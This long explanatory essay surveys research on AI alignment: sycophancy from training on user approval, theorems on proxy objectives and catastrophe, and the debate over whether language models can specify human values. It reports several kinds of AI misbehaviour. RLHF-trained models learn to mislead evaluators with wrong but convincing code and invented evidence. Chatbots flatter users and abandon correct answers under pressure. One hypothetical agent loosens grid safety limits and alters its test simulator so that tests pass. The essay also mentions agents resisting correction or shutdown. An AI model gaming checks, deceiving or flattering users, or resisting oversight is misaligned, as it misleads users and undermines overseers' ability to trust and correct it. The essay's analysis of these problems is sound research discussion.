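The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

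| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have been of incorrect programs, because approving more correct ones would have lowered the error rate.

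The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the programs after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence sounded more plausible.

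When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the same training method did improve correctness, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and actual correctness. An automatic check does not necessarily close that gap, because the programming reward was also an automatic check, but it used two tests out of about 34.

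The results come from small models and evaluators who had only a few minutes, and a programmer with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more mistakes. But the time limits are fairly realistic for a chatbot, since many people rate an answer within seconds of reading it.

### How much flattery comes from training on approval

These experiments support the common view that training chatbots on human preferences makes them sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this view on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. It measured whether each version gave up correct answers when a user objected, took the user's side on matters of opinion, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. The table averages the scores over the three models.

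| Test | After learning from general text | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the flattery in personal advice appeared when the models learned from example answers, before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one of the largest later rises, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify rather than answers people approved of.

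Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training datasets produced it. For every model, the four datasets that produced it most strongly consisted of example answers. The researchers conclude that developers who choose the examples may be more responsible for sycophancy than the people who express preferences.

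Their result does not contradict OpenAI's explanation. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, while OpenAI added live user feedback to the training of a model already in wide use. Approval may also have affected the open models indirectly. Developers often train models on example answers from existing chatbots, and if those chatbots had learned to flatter because people preferred it, models trained on their answers would learn to flatter too.

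*ELEPHANT* adds that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Training on them may still change little if the model already flatters people when that training begins. A developer who wants less flattery would then have to remove it from the earlier training examples and also stop rewarding it later.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Older, simpler tests may now understate sycophancy. Earlier research, reviewed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that ten models changed their answers 46% of the time when a user merely asked whether they were sure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) gave short sycophancy tests to four recent models under six conditions each, and 22 of the 24 results were 0%, though each result was based on only about 30 responses. The paper attributes these low rates to the tests having become too easy. On ten harder questions about personal conflicts, one of the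 same models accepted the user's one-sided account half the time.

Results from longer conversations are much less reassuring. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently wrong and never gave in. The simulated user could argue for up to 25 turns and had to answer each of the chatbot's replies with a new argument. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that assumed a false claim, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A chatbot counted as giving way only if it stated the false claim or stereotype as true, without conditions.

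| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Between 2 and 8 points of the false-fact figures come from questions where the chatbot's first answer already lacked the correction, so sycophancy isn't needed to explain them. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, which could have biased its score. A person checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with 88. Few real users would argue 24 times about one fact, so the 25-turn figures are closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. The five-turn figures are more worrying, because many people will object to an answer four times.

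In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave way on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In 50–89% of the replies they analysed in which a model gave way, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so more knowledge would not have helped in those cases. Appeals to emotion were the most effective tactic and weakened the chatbot's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

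A single sycophancy rate for a model would be misleading because the result depends so much on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that one well-known benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's objections together, which makes it hard to tell which matters. It also cites evidence that a model responds quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

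How people access a model may also affect how sycophantic it is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the same prompts to four models through their public chat apps and through the APIs that software developers use. Researchers usually test models through APIs, while most people use the apps.

### The case for listening to users

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful after the April episode, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users often know things that a paid rater can't, such as what they meant by an unclear question, whether a program ran on their own computer, or whether the bread from a recipe rose. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes to judge code they had no use for, whereas someone who depends on a program may find its faults over the following week. OpenAI was also watching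 user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update.

Williams and colleagues list further reasons why companies want this feedback. It is free, it arrives continually, and it lets a chatbot adapt to each person's needs. Adaptation also creates the risk they found, because the chatbot can learn which tricks work on which users. A model trained on paid raters' scores usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

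Most people also want pleasant answers, and there is nothing wrong with that. Someone whose father has just died may need comfort more than advice, and a beginner who gets an encouraging answer may keep practising. Tests of social sycophancy can't fully separate such warmth from flattery. *ELEPHANT* finds that chatbots protected the user's self-image 47% more than people answering similar questions online did. Those strangers may be blunter than a good friend would be, so part of the gap could be an improvement.

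Other results are harder to explain as kindness. The chatbots in *ELEPHANT* approved of the writer's behaviour in 42% of posts where readers had judged it to be bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. People preferred the sycophantic answers and trusted the models more for them. The answers also made people less willing to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI.

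A thumbs-up records what someone thinks straight after reading an answer, but their opinion may change once they act on it. For this reason, OpenAI's first post promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice whose results soon become clear, such as how to fix a tap. It is less likely to help when a flattering answer also changes how the person sees the outcome. A man whose chatbot told him he was right to stop speaking to his sister may still be satisfied with the answer a year later, partly because he never heard her side.

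Developers can also learn from users' approval without rewarding the model for it. They could read a sample of the conversations that users marked with a thumbs-down, find out what went wrong and fix the cause. This takes more work than training on the ratings directly, but ratings given for the wrong reasons then have less influence on the model. The benefit would shrink if developers then chose between versions of the model by comparing their ratings, because that also favours versions that flatter users more.

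## A proof about capable agents with imperfect objectives

OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o after releasing it. But in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent whose designer has to choose its objective in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, the designer must communicate an enormous amount about what people want before a very capable agent can pursue that objective safely.

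### The designer, the agent and the world

In the model, an outcome is a full record of what happens, and a policy is the agent's plan for acting. The true reward, r*, scores each outcome from −1 to 1 according to what the designer wants. The designer can't write r* down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy, r̂. It then learns the probability of every outcome under every policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Because the agent knows these probabilities, any harm it does comes from the proxy.

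Marklund and colleagues define a consequentialist objective as one that scores only outcomes. Training a system to imitate people instead scores the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

In the proof, mutual information measures, in bits, how much the proxy conveys about the true reward. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone, the mutual information can't exceed k bits. The message can take any form, including computer code, people's comparisons or written principles.

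One of the paper's examples is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because the grid shuts down for protection when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Power cuts become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but would have to foresee all the others to prevent them.

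### Two ways of knowing nothing

To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines.

The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can earn if it contains no information about the world or about what people want. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward that an agent can earn if it understands the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want.

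The paper's example is a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network with random settings controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world roughly as it was, because the robot can't do much else. Now suppose the robot is superintelligent, and a random network scores the images from its camera. The robot does everything it can to get high-scoring images, and the world that produces them may look nothing like ours.

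"Catastrophe" here is a technical term for an average true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between the baselines. If the threshold is 0.5, an average of 0.49 counts as a catastrophe, whether all the outcomes are mediocre or some are excellent and others terrible.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

The theorem also uses attainability, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. Let q be V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the unrelated objective produces. To keep the average true reward at V† or above, the proxy must carry at least this many bits about r*:

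bits ≥ (1/p) × [V† × log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) × log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

The square brackets contain the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q. If q is 0.01 and V† is 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits. The table gives results for two example attainabilities.

| Average true reward needed | Minimum bits if p is one in a million | Minimum bits if p is one in a billion |
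|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 million | 0.21 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.33 million | 2.33 billion |
| 0.9 | 5.51 million | 5.51 billion |

A simplified version of the model shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose that every outcome is either good or worthless, that 1% are good, and that the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. The agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, and nobody knows beforehand which one. It will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy scores highest. Describing one good outcome perfectly doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so for an even chance of a good result, the designer has to make a good outcome score highest in about half the groups. This takes an average of 2.33 bits per group.

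Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for their coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the designer might need millions or billions of them. This probably overstates how much information the designer needs. Specifying one exact record of the future takes far more information than picking out a safe one, because many records may be safe. If one in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify one.

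### Limiting what the agent can do

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent under weak enough optimisation pressure. The agent starts from the best policies that use no information, each equally likely. It then shifts towards those that the proxy favours, while a penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to the start. Each policy's probability becomes proportional to

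starting probability × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. The only further condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. Under light pressure, the noise pushes the agent the wrong way about as often as the right way, while the copy always pushes it the right way. Suppose there are two starting policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the copy is a tenth as strong as the true reward. The average value starts at 0.5 and at first rises by about 0.001 for each unit of pressure, λ.

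They call this result Goldilocks' Law and say that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny, and it doesn't give a designer a way to find the right λ. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a proxy that mostly opposed the true reward would make things worse from the start.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed the same pattern of gain followed by loss. In practice, developers limit optimisation with KL penalties or by stopping training early. But they also lose whatever a more capable agent could have achieved safely, so they have a reason to relax the limits. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, the alignment researcher Alex Turner worried about a world in which many developers each decide how far to turn up such a "knob", and expected somebody to turn it too far.

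### When the proxy leaves something out

In an earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a similar conclusion without counting bits. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, and assume that the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

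The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. The table adds made-up starting values and assumes that none of the four numbers can fall below 0.

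| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the agent could still trade it for revenue. They also prove that true value eventually falls below any given level if the unmeasured attributes can fall far enough and the problem meets a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

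In this model, every proxy that omits something people value causes harm by diverting resources. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues also covers proxies that include everything people value but score it inaccurately. However, the theorem describes averages over many possible true rewards, and it requires strong assumptions about how those rewards are distributed.

The published responses so far address the older model. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In one example, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy measures only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee a loss. Compactness also rules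 out any true value with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Marklund and colleagues avoid this second problem, since their rewards never fall below −1.

Neth's simpler condition is that some unmeasured good is above its minimum today, and that any world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems a reasonable description of well-being on the website, though the result, like the original theorem, concerns only the long run.

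*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the older model to agents that care about everything people care about but weigh those things differently. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it serves as many cheap meals as it can and gives up satisfaction entirely.

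Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists however closely the designers require it to match the true values. They construct one by copying the true values and adding a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Random tests would almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser would find it. They admit that this proxy isn't natural and that they show only that it exists. To say how likely a catastrophic proxy is, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Marklund and colleagues assume probabilities for the true reward and for the world, so they can draw conclusions about averages.

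### Are most outcomes nearly worthless?

Marklund and colleagues assume that an agent with an unrelated objective would nearly always produce a nearly worthless outcome. This is plausible if an outcome can be any arrangement of matter, since hardly any arrangements contain people. Their robot example supports the assumption less well than they suggest, because the easiest way for the robot to get a particular camera image may be to hold a picture in front of the lens. The world could survive that unless the robot went to great lengths to protect the picture.

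The main theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in one town is bad gives no information about whether a blackout in the next town is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest attainability of any group. They expect this to change little because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group can't reach the others either.

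That seems wrong for some groups. "The agent switches itself off and people carry on as before" covers a vast number of possible futures. Nobody can predict which would happen, but the agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If p for that group is 1, the minimum in the example falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. An agent that switches itself off is useless, and the designer would still have to convey what "off" means. But the size of the bound depends on whether people can describe safe outcomes in broad terms.

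### What a pretrained model already knows

A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, would provide at most 300,000 bits, well short of 2.33 million. But a reward model seldom learns from comparisons alone. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers usually make one by further training a large language model, which already has the understanding of language that the task requires. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that a standard reward model's performance on unfamiliar answers depends largely on the internal representations it inherits from that language model.

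A model with 8 billion parameters has enough room for the information. Stored at 16 bits each, the parameters take up 128 billion bits, about 55 times the 2.33 billion in the table. Most of those bits presumably concern things other than human values, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much information about values the model contains.

The LessWrong post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that language models have changed the problem, because the word "happiness" appears so often in their training text that they learn more or less what people mean by it before anyone trains them to follow instructions. Developers can then convey values in a fairly short, plain-English document. The post calls the problem tractable rather than solved, because users can still trick models into acting against those values and models sometimes fail without being tricked.

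This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts all the information in the finished proxy, wherever it came from. A short document may be enough because most of the information needed is already in the human-written text that the model learned from. That text also describes how the world works. The theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the world beyond what the true reward reveals, and a proxy built from a language model probably breaks this assumption. Such a proxy could focus on outcomes that an agent might actually reach, so it would need fewer bits.

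A language model may know a great deal about good writing, but developers still have to get that knowledge into the reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence favour trivial text. If the reward is the logarithm of a word's probability, a word with a probability of 90% earns −0.11 and one with a probability of 10% earns −2.30, so the model learns to write whatever is most predictable.

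### Bits and undetermined concepts

The theorem makes Yudkowsky's argument about unnatural categories more precise by giving a minimum number of bits that a trainer must supply. The minimum depends on how rare good outcomes are and how hard it is to foresee which ones the agent could reach. Yudkowsky counts the rules that fit a set of labels, but that count doesn't show how much more information the trainer would have to give. Examples on which two rules agree carry no bits about which rule the trainer meant.

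The calculation assumes that a true reward exists and that the designer could in principle transmit it. In a case like Terri Schiavo's, there may be no settled answer to transmit. The theorem also doesn't address how training turns information into a goal.

### Whether current systems fit the model

Developers usually train a chatbot by reinforcement learning for a limited time and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, though it may still behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximisers. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that maximising an objective seemed the wrong way to think about the properties people want from a powerful AI. Much of a language model's training also consists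 of imitating human text, which isn't a consequentialist objective.

The model fits better when developers reward an agent for the results of long tasks and let it find its own methods, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Even then, the theorem applies only if the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues prove nothing about agents that keep learning what people want, but they think such agents could do better. These agents could learn from feedback on their actions, by asking about outcomes they are unsure of, or by observing the world.

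In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who keeps changing the proxy can reach the best possible state if the agent leaves every attribute outside the current proxy untouched. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes that matter most and least to people at that point, relative to the resources each requires. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't. Neth instead suggests stopping the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse and trying to build a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but it can't guarantee the best result. Both methods fail if the agent can prevent people from changing its objective or switching it off.

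## Language models that judge human values well

Today's language models seem to understand most of what people mean, which leaves a designer with less to communicate. If someone asks a current chatbot whether a molecular smiley face is a smiling person, or whether a restaurant has satisfied its customers by giving them laughing gas, it will normally answer no and give sensible reasons. Yudkowsky used the smiley face to show how a trained machine could go wrong, so these answers look like evidence against his argument about unnatural categories. He replies that he always expected advanced machines to understand such things, and that the hard part is making them act on what they understand.

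### Loosemore and the genie

People argued about this before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked stories in which a machine built to make people happy puts everyone on a drip or covers the galaxy with smiley faces. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring human brains so that everyone was happiest sitting in a bottle. Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea. Hibbard had already made this charge of contradiction, and Loosemore developed it further.

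Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's goals against what its programmers say they intended. He warned that the machine might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would do the rewiring before it checked. The answer seems to depend on how the programmers write the check. Rewiring them first would break a rule that no plan may go ahead without their approval, but it would score well if the check were one more quantity to maximise, such as the programmers' satisfaction.

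Loosemore thought the stories assumed a machine that stores facts and goals as explicit statements and reasons from them by logic. Such a machine would treat its conclusions as beyond question, even though it would know that its concepts were vague and its reasoning fallible. He called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He preferred designs in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy most of a large set of weak constraints, so that no single statement of the goal can dominate. Humans, he said, are working examples of this design, while the other has none.

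Language models are much closer to Loosemore's design than to the logical one. But networks of this kind have learned to flatter users and approve of their harmful plans, and some people have done terrible things for a single goal.

The charge of infallibility is also mistaken. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that Yudkowsky's machine would listen to people's protests, understand them, and learn that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. This machine has no false beliefs that better reasoning could correct. Similarly, a waiter paid per smile can know that the owner would object to the gas.

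Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. His main point was that programmers have to give a goal to an early, weak version of the machine, when neither they nor the machine understand human values well. The machine may later understand those values perfectly, but it will already be pursuing the goal it was given. The programmers can't ask the finished superintelligence what goal they should have written at the start.

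This argument assumes that a system has a goal before it understands human values. But developers first train a language model on human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people value, and only then shape how it behaves.

### Barnett's case and the replies

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three achievements:

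1. A system understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of.
2. Developers have specified human values if they have a function they can consult, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
3. A system cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett's claim was about specifying human values. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand them, and he did not claim that anyone knew how to make one care about them. A system that understands human values may still lie or stay silent about them, so its understanding alone does not give developers a function they can use. GPT-4, however, answered moral questions openly and usually sensibly. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good, and treat the answer as an adequate "human value function".

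To show that MIRI had expected this to be difficult, Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which its researcher Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares had also called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. A year after his post, Barnett regretted its careless wording and made the point more simply. He said that many people who worried about AI around 2015 had imagined a machine that pursued a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

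In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to be put into the machine's goals, which he considered harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit of information.

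Bensinger explained why it might be harder to teach a system good values than accurate beliefs. A flaw in its reasoning about biology will probably also cause mistakes in chemistry, so training that rewards general competence corrects false beliefs. The same training doesn't correct its values, because a system that cares less about people need not be any worse at astrophysics.

One commenter objected that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the training examples test whether the system behaves well, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as factual errors. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that developers train to make diamonds. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it predicts that making diamonds for now will let it do so later. It will behave exactly like a system whose goal is to make diamonds, so training won't select against it.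 This resembles the cake problem that Armstrong and Mindermann studied, in which different combinations of goals and reasoning produce the same choices. Bensinger's example shows that good behaviour in training can't prove a good motive, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such a system.

Another exchange concerned how useful such a judge is to developers. A commenter summed up Barnett's case as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Someone replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody would think that this solved much. Barnett's defenders pointed out that the person would be slow, lack most of the context, and be less intelligent than the system asking, while a language model could be part of the system. Developers can also have a model judge millions of training examples, which is impossible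 by phone. Still, the comparison shows that a system with access to good judgement won't necessarily follow it.

Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. This concession seems more important than he made it sound, because his 2013 argument relied on AI's understanding coming too late to help.

### What the earlier essays argued

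The two sides also disagree about what Yudkowsky originally wrote. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building points the device at her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

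In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He pointed out that the pump is not an AI, and that the post concerns how much information a good goal has to contain, not what a superintelligence could understand. The text supports him. But throughout the post, the man cannot put what he wants into a form the device accepts, and Barnett thinks language models have reduced this difficulty.

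*Magical Categories* supports Barnett more directly. In it, Yudkowsky writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", rather than of coercing an AI into doing what people want, as beginners think. By communication he means conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully mark out. He also compares Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves, hoping it will produce winning ones. Chess programs built around neural networks have since surpassed every human player, though the best known of them also search through possible moves. On both points he seems to have underestimated what learning from examples could achieve.

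But the essay treats communication as only part of the problem. In one of its examples, a machine has learned the concept of a smile perfectly and forces people's faces into permanent smiles. The essay also concludes that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labelled examples. Language models did go beyond it, by learning from text in which people describe, explain and argue about what they value. That text includes years of argument about Terri Schiavo's case, while a set of ancient photographs labelled "living" and "dead" contains nothing about a case like hers.

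Yudkowsky did present communication as a major difficulty, as his critics say, but he never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. The success of language models is strong evidence against the idea that nobody could convey these boundaries to a machine before it became dangerous. It is only weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a system trained to predict human writing has to learn what people call happiness, whether or not happiness is a natural category in Yudkowsky's sense.

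One of Barnett's commenters framed the remaining disagreement better. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful systems care robustly, so that their good behaviour carries over to new situations and survives much greater optimisation pressure.

### How closely models agree with people

People think highly of the moral advice that language models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. However, these ratings measure approval, and people can approve of advice because it is pleasant or fluently written, even if it is wrong.

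Tests that compare the decisions of language models and people have found systematic differences. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might advise an employee against reporting a fraud, but also against keeping quiet if asked about that instead, a conflict that a person would usually notice.

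The molecular smiley face is now a poor test of how a model judges strange cases. People have discussed it online since 2006, so a model trained on the internet has probably read that it does not count as a smile, which is in effect the label Yudkowsky thought trainers would forget to provide. A fairer test would use odd cases that nobody has written about. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before doctors could keep an unconscious body breathing for years, then ask it about the Schiavo case. Its answers would show how much that text reveals about a question its authors never faced.

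Where people disagree, a model's high rate of agreement with them can be misleading. Suppose 60% of people think that a man was wrong to stop speaking to his sister and 40% think he was right. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The model agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but this doesn't show that the majority is right. If developers used its verdicts as a reward, the reward would give no weight to the view of the 40%.

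A language model may be much better at judging a quarrel between two strangers than one involving its own user. The chatbots tested in *ELEPHANT* often approved of behaviour that most readers had condemned, and in those tests the person asking was the one who had behaved badly.

Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, and models probably meet it for most familiar questions. That judgement is good enough for deciding whether a chatbot's reply was rude, but few people would want one person's first answer to determine what a very powerful system should do with the world.

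### From ratings to written principles

Developers already use language models to judge other models during training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early method, developed at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and used it in two stages.

1. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers in the light of a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers.
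2. The model produced pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle.

The second stage is ordinary RLHF, except that an AI model replaced the human judges for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Researchers call this general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Wang and colleagues describe it as having the same mathematical structure as RLHF.

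The principles have since become longer and more general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons for its guidance and relies mostly on judgement, with only a few absolute rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical commitments for now, because imperfect training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. This partly answers a point Yudkowsky raised against Barnett. Yudkowsky thought the concepts most worth putting into a machine's goals, such as low impact or accepting correction, were missing from the training text because people do not live by them. A commenter replied that people do write about them, and developers can now name them in a document.

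OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

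Written principles solve some problems with ratings. Anyone can read a principle and object to it, which they can't do with a preference for flattery spread across a hundred thousand thumbs-up ratings. A developer who finds that a model flatters its users can add a sentence about flattery and have the judge score the answers again, without hiring anyone to compare them. A principle can also apply to situations that no rater has seen. For example, "Do not deceive the user" rules out lying about a failed travel booking, even if the people who wrote it never thought about travel.

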